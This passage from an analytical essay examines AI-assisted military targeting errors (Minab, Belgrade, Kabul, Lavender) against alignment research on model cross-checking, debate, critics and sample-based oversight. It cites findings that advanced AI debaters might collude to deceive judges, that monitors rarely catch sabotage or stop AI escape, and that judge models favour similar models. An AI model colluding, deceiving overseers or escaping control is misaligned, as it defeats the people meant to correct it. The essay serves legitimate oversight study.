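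US forces used AI in the campaign. According to the Times, Anthropic's model Claude worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, the two systems together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account includes the school among those suggestions. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades.

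The claims that AI contributed are less specific. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Bloomberg's "overreliance" finding is harder to dismiss because it reportedly comes from officials involved in the review. The Russian-language summary in Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026) identifies the system as Maven.

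Overreliance could mean that software proposed the school, that it moved the school up the list, or that staff assumed the software had checked something it had not. The third reading would fit both the March and the September reports. In that case, people would have made the original error years earlier, and staff would have missed a chance to find it because they trusted the software. Until investigators publish the steps that led to this target, this explanation is only a possibility.

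Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. He is right about the search, but the advantage comes from the extra information rather than the software. A model given only the old entry would also have classified the building as a naval facility.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If the AI compares entries with recent imagery and public maps, it could catch another error like the one at Minab. If it checks entries for consistency with the rest of the database, it will mostly confirm the existing entries.

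### The embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made a very similar error long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had nominated the building as a target because it believed this was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, the CIA director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An officer had the arms agency's correct street address but no map that marked the building. The officer estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, a technique unsuited to aiming bombs, and mistakenly placed it at the embassy.

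Reviewers then compared the result with the military and intelligence databases, none of which had the embassy in the right place. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. Tenet said that no stage of the target review had caught the bad estimate or the database error.

The review in Europe was particularly weak. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who explained the bombing to the Chinese government, said that staff there had checked the coordinates against information an analyst had entered from the same nomination, a process he called circular. In the model above, nearly all of that check's misses were shared.

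The mistake at Minab came from the database, whereas in the Belgrade case the databases failed to catch a new mistake because they lacked a fact that would have contradicted it. A rule to distrust old entries might have helped at Minab, but it would not have flagged the embassy in Belgrade, which had no entry at its correct location and could be found only by asking someone who had been there.

Doubts went unheeded in both cases. Tenet told the committee that an intelligence officer had questioned the arms agency's location before the bombing and raised the issue with colleagues, but failed to stop the strike. Twenty years later, the analyst at Minab left a note that nobody saw.

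Tenet called database maintenance "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and said it had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. In 2026, retired general Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

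### When one model checks another

Many proposals for scalable oversight use one AI model to check another, because people are too slow or too few. Their proponents usually hope that two models from different companies will make different mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies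 and had different architectures.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the share of the first model's errors that the checker would miss also depends on how often the checker is wrong on the same questions. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If the questions the first model misses are no harder than usual for the checker, the checker will be wrong on 10% of them and repeat the same wrong answer on 6%. If the models struggle with similar questions, so that the checker is wrong on half of the first model's mistakes, it will endorse 30% of them. An operator who knew only that each model was 90% accurate could not tell which case applied.

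When the two models make different errors, they disagree, and a person can use the disagreement to decide what to check. Matching errors are more dangerous because the models agree, so a person sees no reason to check.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. This correction matters because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. The paper found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

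That trend complicates oversight because, although more capable models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones may get past a checker of the same generation. Both studies mostly used questions with known answers and a fixed set of options, so they do not give an error rate for reading a satellite image or judging a target folder. Their results are still a reason to test a pair of models together before relying on one to check the other.

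Goel and colleagues also studied training a stronger model on examples labeled by a weaker one. The stronger model improved more when the two had different knowledge. For a checker, too, having knowledge the other model lacks can matter as much as overall accuracy.

Choosing a different model addresses only errors that come from how the models learned. At Minab, the main problem was in the evidence. Two models with nothing in common could both reasonably conclude from the old entry that the building belonged to the navy. Replacing one of them with a better model would have helped only if the new model also had a newer photograph, the 2019 note or a public map.

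The way a check is set up can also make separate reviewers less independent. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer before researching a question became more confident in it even when it was wrong. A model asked whether it agrees with another model's conclusion may be influenced in a similar way. It would be safer to give the checker the coordinates and the outside evidence, ask what is there, and then compare its answer with the first model's. In that kind of check, a second copy of the same model with a public map would have been more likely to find the school than a rival company's model with the old database entry.

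## Having a second party argue against the target

Reviewers with separate information can still miss an error if none of them is looking for one. Armed forces sometimes appoint a red team, a group whose job is to argue against a plan or an assessment. Alignment researchers study debate, a more formal version of the same idea.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

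In their example, the question is where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point but can follow both.

The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues admit needs testing. They illustrate it with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the primes below a million, and also says how many fall below half a million. Her figure for either the lower or the upper half must then be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice and Bob keep halving the range. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

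A dispute about the warehouse could narrow in the same way, from whether the brigade uses the building to whether the location data is precise enough to place the phone there rather than in the building next door. The approver can check that on a map without knowing anything else about intercepts.

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time. It won 74.4% of the time when its opponent did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

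Neither program could fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues treat this restriction as a requirement. They write that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A written critique is like a debate with one objection and no reply. William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Reviewing such work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models write better critiques, but their own work is harder to criticise.

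### What judges gained in the early experiments

In two 2022 experiments, one and two rounds of debate about short stories did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then recruited debaters mostly from New York University's debate team and let the judge decide when to stop. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and tested both human and model judges. The first row below comes from Michael and colleagues, and the other two from Khan and colleagues.

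| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Near even odds | 74% | 84% |
| Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both studies hid the story from the judges. Human judges did about ten percentage points better when they heard both sides. The debates between people were 68% as long as the consultancies.

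Michael and colleagues found no such advantage when GPT-4 argued. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. The quality of the critic therefore matters a good deal. When judges made mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence 46% of the time. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

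As Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, a model judge became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Similarly, tuning targeting software on officers' approvals could make the software more persuasive and the officers' judgments less accurate. A critic arguing against the target might reduce this effect.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, though consultancy is a weak baseline.

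Their open debate is closer to a target review. One AI chooses the answer it prefers and a second must oppose it. When the first AI chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake much more often than in open consultancy, where nobody opposed it. When it chose correctly, judges rejected its answer somewhat more often. In the earlier terms, the opponent raised both *d*, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and *f*, the share of right ones they reject.

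Overall, though, judges were more accurate without an opponent on the tasks where they could not see the source article. The first AI was right 88% of the time on these tasks, and the doubt the opponent raised about right answers outweighed its successes against wrong ones. A force might still prefer to have an opponent if it considers a mistaken strike worse than a missed target, since accuracy counts the two errors equally.

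### When the debaters outclass the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating *G* and the system trying to defeat it has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points lower at a game would win about one time in eleven. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured how each role's skill changed with it. They then estimated the success of oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, adding intermediate overseers wherever that would help:

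| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues correctly cite debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but the comparison makes debate look better than it is. A judge could pick the correct side half the time by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At that gap, the judge learns almost nothing from the debate.

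More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not much harder to judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Better training for approvers may therefore help as much as a better critic. Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If one company supplied both the nominating software and the critic, a force would have to test that assumption.

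A capable debater can also build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose software nominates the warehouse based on 200 small correlations between phone movements and truck journeys. The critic has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but can't say which correlation is at fault, and so loses under the original rules.

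Theorists have tried several remedies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules that let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation. But the nominating side has to write out its entire argument in a form people can judge, so debate saves much less effort than it otherwise would.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead shifts the burden to the system making the claim. That system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and a second system, the estimator, only assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. In the warehouse case, the critic could mark all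 200 correlations as doubtful, and the nominator would have to show that the doubt about a specific one was misplaced.

Some sound arguments also lose under these rules. An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion is not overturned by small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The warehouse nomination is not very stable because it needs every one of its claims to be true. Five independent claims that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all being true, but at 90% each the chance falls to 59%. An earlier draft of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects that draft's definition of stability.

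*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. The critic can either challenge one part of the argument or show that the whole depends too heavily on single parts. The paper's example involves published research, but it carries over to intelligence reports. Suppose analysts have twelve separate reports and have agreed that more than half must support the claim about missile parts. The nominator says that eight do. If the claim doesn't have the required support, at least two of the eight must be wrong, so a critic who examines one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. With only seven reports in support, a single bad one would leave the claim without a majority, and the critic's chance could be as low as one in seven.

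A nomination based on a single human source, which Israel reportedly allowed for people flagged by Lavender, would fail this test. The critic would only need to show that nothing else supported the claim, not that the source was wrong.

### Critics as graders, and true evidence that misleads

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model grade a stronger one's work. Developers could use such grades as training rewards, but the study measured only their accuracy. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, the critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so no evidence was hidden from it.

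The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. In the earlier example, where reviewers let through 50 of 100 wrong nominations, a drop of that size would stop seven to ten more.

The critic helped only in the pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were a witness statement, and they did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a headquarters could easily make the same mistake by recording that "the red team raised concerns" without checking them.

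A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which is useful when the listener has little time.

People may also judge a critic by how it argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Neither side could invent facts. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an appeal to the first thing the reader had learned. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong.

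Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also could not show that any one technique worked alone. Still, the nominator in a target review speaks first and usually knows the jargon. An approver who starts with the phrase "rocket brigade depot" may interpret everything afterwards with that label in mind.

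*AI safety via debate* assumes that the truth has an advantage, but that advantage may be smallest for the people who most need help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when listeners were unsure, language models were equally persuasive whether they argued for true or false answers. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when the listener was already confident of the truth. An approver who knows about the warehouse only from the slide is in the same position as the unsure listeners.

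A debate can change the judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can win honestly while choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them. Each choice may convey very little, but the effect builds up over many rounds. For example, software could correctly nominate one depot after another and each time mention details that made the surrounding district look hostile. Officers might then become readier to strike there. Holland and colleagues suggest that the opposing side check for a persistent slant across rounds, as well as errors in each claim.

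### Red teams after the Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul fired on a car that they believed was about to attack the airport. They killed ten civilians, including Zemari Ahmadi, whom they had watched for eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He attributed it to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021).

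According to Janes, Said told reporters that the failure was in connecting the intelligence to a specific house and car. He did not doubt the intelligence itself. The crew had information about an attack and saw a man whose movements seemed to fit, so each new observation strengthened their belief that he was involved.

Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that the review recommended placing people with the strike team to question its conclusions. In Air Force Times, which carried the same story, Said explains that a red team member might have told the crew that the activity they were seeing could be nefarious, but "it could also be very benign".

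This is a good case for a critic, who would have needed no new data to ask whether an innocent driver would have behaved differently. The crew showed the same weakness as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, who became more confident when they found any support. But the review did not test whether a red team would have stopped the strike, and a crew that expected an attack within minutes might have overruled the red team.

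Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised his findings as too narrow and argued that his own account raised questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The criticism has some force, since confirmation bias is not limited to emergencies. Outsiders could do little to settle the matter because the full report was classified. The Intercept (2021) notes that the public received a one-page summary and that Said did not share the specific intelligence.

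The Pentagon took up the idea more broadly in 2022, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan called for red teams to counter cognitive bias in targeting, including for targets that nobody had to strike quickly. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to develop training and doctrine for reducing civilian harm.

The programme soon lost its political support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reported in 2025 that the new Trump administration had sought to close the centre, but needed Congress to repeal the law requiring it. That law could keep the centre open without ensuring that commanders considered its advice. It is unclear how much of the red-team work survived until the war with Iran in 2026. The reported Pentagon review listed staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike, but these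 cuts could have affected target analysts as easily as red teams.

### What the critic has to see

An approver could judge a debate without seeing the raw intelligence, provided that the critic could see it. In the story experiments, the judge saw only certified quotations, but both debaters could read the whole source. Secrecy does more damage when it excludes the critic, because nobody can then point out when the sentence after a quotation changes its meaning.

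Khan and colleagues found that a model judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the side defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. The judge did best with quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues expect debate to be useful only where debaters can support their claims with evidence that somebody can verify.

An intelligence agency might accept a similar arrangement. It could certify that a translated sentence appears in a particular recording without releasing the recording to the approver, and give one cleared critic access to the rest. This could still be difficult when several agencies hold different parts of the evidence, because a critic cleared for the imagery may not be cleared for the intercept.

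A second party with access to the same files can find a mistake in the reasoning, as in Kabul, but would have needed more than those files at Minab, where the target entry was out of date.

Some targeting software already searches for information outside the target folder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Palantir's Collateral Concern Check looks for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always searches the global No Strike List, a catalogue of protected sites that can be out of date. Commanders can add other sources, and Palantir suggests phone-location data, social media and reports from aid groups. This tool could help a critic, but the people who nominate the target should not be the only ones who choose its sources and search distance.

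### What a critic of nominations would need

The nominator should commit to specific claims before the critic replies. In the digit experiment, the liar did much better when it could change its lie. In targeting, a nominator could gradually shift from "the building stores missile parts" to "the brigade has used the building" once the first claim became hard to defend. The second claim might still justify a strike, but the approver would need to treat it as a new nomination with new evidence.

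The critic must also be allowed to agree. Irving and colleagues did not want anyone to have to argue for a falsehood, and the critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could endorse a solution. If a red team must object to every target, the approver can't tell from its objections which targets are wrong. But if the red team works for the officer whose targets it reviews, it may agree too readily. An independent commander should judge the critic's work and give credit for objections that turn out to be correct, not for the number of targets stopped.

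An objection should point to something the approver can check. If the objection is only that "the link to the brigade seems weak," the approver has to weigh one person's confidence against another's. A more useful objection is "the phone could have been in the building next door," because the approver then knows which file to open. Someone must then answer the objection in writing before the strike goes ahead, unless the commander decides that waiting is more dangerous than striking without an answer and signs for that decision.

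Before relying on a critic, a force could run the test that Elasky and colleagues propose, which measures whether the critic spots errors better than the approver and whether the approver checks the critic's claims. Trainers could mix nominations containing known mistakes with sound ones, then compare approvers' decisions with and without the critic.

The approver needs time as well. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read. For 1,000 nominations in a day, that is more than 60 hours of reading, or three approvers working around the clock. A 150-word critique would take well under a minute to read, or about ten hours for the whole list, but following up the objections would take longer.

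Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made judges more accurate, which supports keeping the exchange short. But there is some evidence for a longer one, because in a third of the human judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's reasoning. A sensible compromise would be one critique of every planned target, with a reply only when the critique has changed the approver's mind.

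Some cases should be left undecided. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts in which human judges were less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. An approver who is unsure about a warehouse can likewise send the case back for more intelligence.

### The case against waiting

David Deptula, the retired general who defended automation in targeting, thinks caution has already led to deaths. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and that restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

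Deptula blames the delay in Syria on a rule that forbade strikes on some targets without complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and having a critic write one page does not create such a rule. But Deptula's objection still applies to any extra step that a cautious headquarters might turn into another required signature, and he expects a war with China to involve thousands of targets a day.

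Restraint can also have very little downside. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, told the magazine about escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010. He and his wingman feared killing people in the town, so they decided not to bomb the buildings the convoy was taking fire from. The fire was not destroying vehicles, and a gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

Neither anecdote says how often waiting is worth it. Let *e* be the share of nominations reaching the critic that are wrong. The critic leads the approver to reject a further share *u* of the wrong ones, but a share *v* of the right ones is lost to mistaken objections and a share *w* to delay. If *H* is the harm done by a wrong strike and *L* the loss from missing a right target, the critic is worth having when

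$$e\,u\,H > (1-e)(v+w)\,L$$

The left side is the harm the critic prevents, and the right side is the harm from losing good targets. Suppose a tenth of the nominations are wrong and the critic stops a further tenth of those, about the best result in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, the critic does more harm than good once the force loses more than one in 90 of its good targets. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad, the limit rises to one in nine.

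Commanders will disagree about *H* and *L*, but delay affects some targets far more than others. For the warehouse, *w* is close to zero and a written critique requires little beyond staff time. With a mobile launcher, there may be time only for someone in the room to ask what else the target could be, which is roughly what Said recommended after Kabul.

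## Checking a sample instead of every target

A reviewer who spends one minute on each nomination still needs many hours to get through a list of thousands. Spot-checking takes less time because reviewers closely examine only a sample.

### What 300 checks can show

Suppose reviewers draw 300 nominations at random, examine each one thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The software may still make mistakes. If it were wrong on 1% of nominations, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be

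$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

That would happen only about one time in twenty, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if they find no errors in *n* checks, they can be equally confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

The length of the list makes almost no difference, provided the sample is a small part of it. Three hundred checks tell an army about as much about 37,000 names as about 3,700, which makes sampling attractive to a force with too few reviewers. But a sample of that size is poor at finding rare faults:

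| Checks, none finding an error | Error rate probably below | Chance of missing a fault in 1 of 100 | Chance of missing a fault in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 5% |

If 1 in 1,000 names on a list of 37,000 is wrong, the list has 37 wrong names, and a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 names to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. At an hour per check, that would take 42 people working around the clock about three days.

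AI developers have the same difficulty, since a model may behave well in a small trial and fail once it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of questions, so they could forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Targeting staff would struggle to copy this method, because it relies on the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes it possible to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. The warehouse either holds missile parts or doesn't, and rereading the folder won't show how close the nomination came to being wrong.

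Checking a sample also leaves the rest of the list unchanged. If 3,700 of 37,000 names are wrong and reviewers examine 300, they will remove about 30 wrong names and leave about 3,670.

### The reported test of Lavender

*'Lavender'*, the +972 investigation (Abraham, 2024), describes a spot-check by the Israeli army early in the Gaza war. According to its sources, officers had until then used the Lavender system only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised sweeping use of the system's lists, and officers were from then on to treat its classification of a person much like an order.

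Ynetnews relays a similar account from the Guardian of random sampling, a 90% result and approval for extensive use, though the two newspapers may have relied on the same officers. Wood and colleagues point out that outsiders know about Lavender mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

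The Israeli military rejects the account. In its full statement, printed in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database", not a list of confirmed operatives its forces may attack, and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. The statement doesn't mention an accuracy test.

Some evidence counts against the broadest of these denials. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected links to armed groups. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation makes it hard to claim that no such tool existed, but it doesn't confirm the test or show how officers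 used the results.

If the account is right, the uncertainty in the 90% is easy to calculate. For a sample of *n* names in which a share *p* are correct, the 95% range is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Abraham gives no exact sample size, but with 300 names the true accuracy rate would lie between about 87% and 93%. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the rate held for all of them, between about 2,400 and 5,000 were wrongly marked. With a sample of 800, the range would be about 2,900 to 4,500.

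These are estimates of wrong names, not of people killed by mistake, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But they support Viveros Álvarez's (2024) argument in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, published on the Red Cross's law blog, that even a confirmed low margin of error would endanger thousands of civilians if a system produces targets fast enough.

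"90% accurate" can also have several meanings. *Precision* is the share of the people flagged who belong in the category, and *recall* is the share of the people in the category whom the system flags. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) treats both as refinements of plain accuracy. The reported 90% must be precision, because if Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of the civilians among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, it would have flagged more than 200,000 civilians. The test also did not show how many militants the system missed.

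### What the analysts checked the names against

The range of 87% to 93% accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that the analysts were right about all 300 people, and a larger sample would not correct any mistakes they made.

Suppose the analysts confirmed 270 names and rejected 30, but one in twenty of their confirmations was wrong. The true accuracy would be 85.5%, and a list of 37,000 would contain about 5,400 wrong names instead of 3,700. Analysts who consulted the same phone records and surveillance files as the software could easily make such mistakes, as at Minab, where reviewers kept confirming an old entry. Abraham does not say what evidence the analysts used. The 90% is therefore best read as the rate at which they agreed with Lavender.

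The training data could not have provided an independent answer either. Human Rights Watch says the tool in the presentation used "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers give the software examples of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed. The software then looks for people in the larger group who resemble the examples. Since nobody has established who in that group is a civilian, developers can't count how many civilians the software flags. Someone has to investigate a sample of the flagged people, so the army was right to do that, but how thoroughly it did so is an open question.

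A sample check depends as much on the standard analysts apply as on the evidence they have. *Affiliation* with Hamas covers more people than membership of its armed wing, and one of Abraham's sources asked whether it included someone who helped the group without a salary or who had left it. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Analysts who used the same loose definition would have marked some of the system's worst mistakes as correct.

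A measured error rate can depend heavily on the standard of review. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write up doctors' consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard changed. Lavender's analysts were answering a narrower question, so their result probably depended less on the standard, but a commander who hears "90%" should still ask what counted as correct.

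Even when a name was correct, a strike could miss that person, and a test of names would not have detected this. Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza constantly changed phones or handed them to relatives, and that the army sometimes bombed a house when the intended target was not inside.

### Errors that gather in one group or period

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a harmless example of an average that hides a weakness. A program recognises cats 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, 571 of cats and 429 of dogs, its overall accuracy is 90.7%. That would satisfy a customer who was promised 90%, but accuracy would fall below 90% if most of the customer's own photographs were of dogs.

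Lavender's reported errors seem to have clustered in a similar way. Abraham's sources said it sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants. They said it also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

Suppose civil defence workers made up 5% of the names and the system was wrong about 60% of them. It could still reach 90% accuracy overall if it was wrong about only 7.4% of everyone else. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 civil defence workers, nine of them wrongly marked. Analysts would see the group's high error rate if they recorded occupations, but not if they recorded only "right" or "wrong". Even with occupations recorded, the sample would include so few civil defence workers that their true error rate could be anywhere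 from about 36% to 80%.

A sample can also miss errors that arise after it is checked. A senior officer told Abraham that the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because the army moved the threshold. On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. When officers defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, more police and civil defence personnel appeared on the list.

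If higher scores made a correct identification more likely, the names added at a lower threshold were more often wrong than those already on the list. For example, if 90% of 20,000 names at the original threshold were correct, but only 70% of another 17,000 added at a lower threshold were, the combined list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%. Abraham does not report which threshold the sample came from, so applying the 90% figure to all 37,000 names may overstate the list's accuracy.

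At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) found large changes over time in a very different system, ChatGPT. The rate at which ChatGPT models misbehaved in ordinary use often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

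### When occasional checks are enough

Sampling works well for the many kinds of automated decision that Paul Christiano calls low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes situation, no handful of decisions matters much. The system's average behaviour matters, over a period far longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. Developers therefore don't have to foresee every difficult case. They can let the system make mistakes, train it on them, and accept the small amount of harm.

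Christiano also puts this mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a result, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The limit on the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. When the number of decisions quadruples, that limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. This kind of limit suits software that sorts a headquarters' routine mail, because a misfiled letter does little harm and a clerk will probably notice it within a day.

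Checking only a sample doesn't suit strikes, because ρ includes deaths that no later decision can reverse, and *k* is large. If a system nominates 100 targets a day and errors take a month to discover, it will make about 3,000 more nominations before anyone can correct the first mistake.

Abraham's sources nevertheless describe officers reasoning as though the condition held. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said, explaining that officers could go ahead without being sure about a particular person because the system was right often enough. That reasoning is sensible for mail, but the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify each target, and an average can't be used to tell which tenth of the names is wrong.

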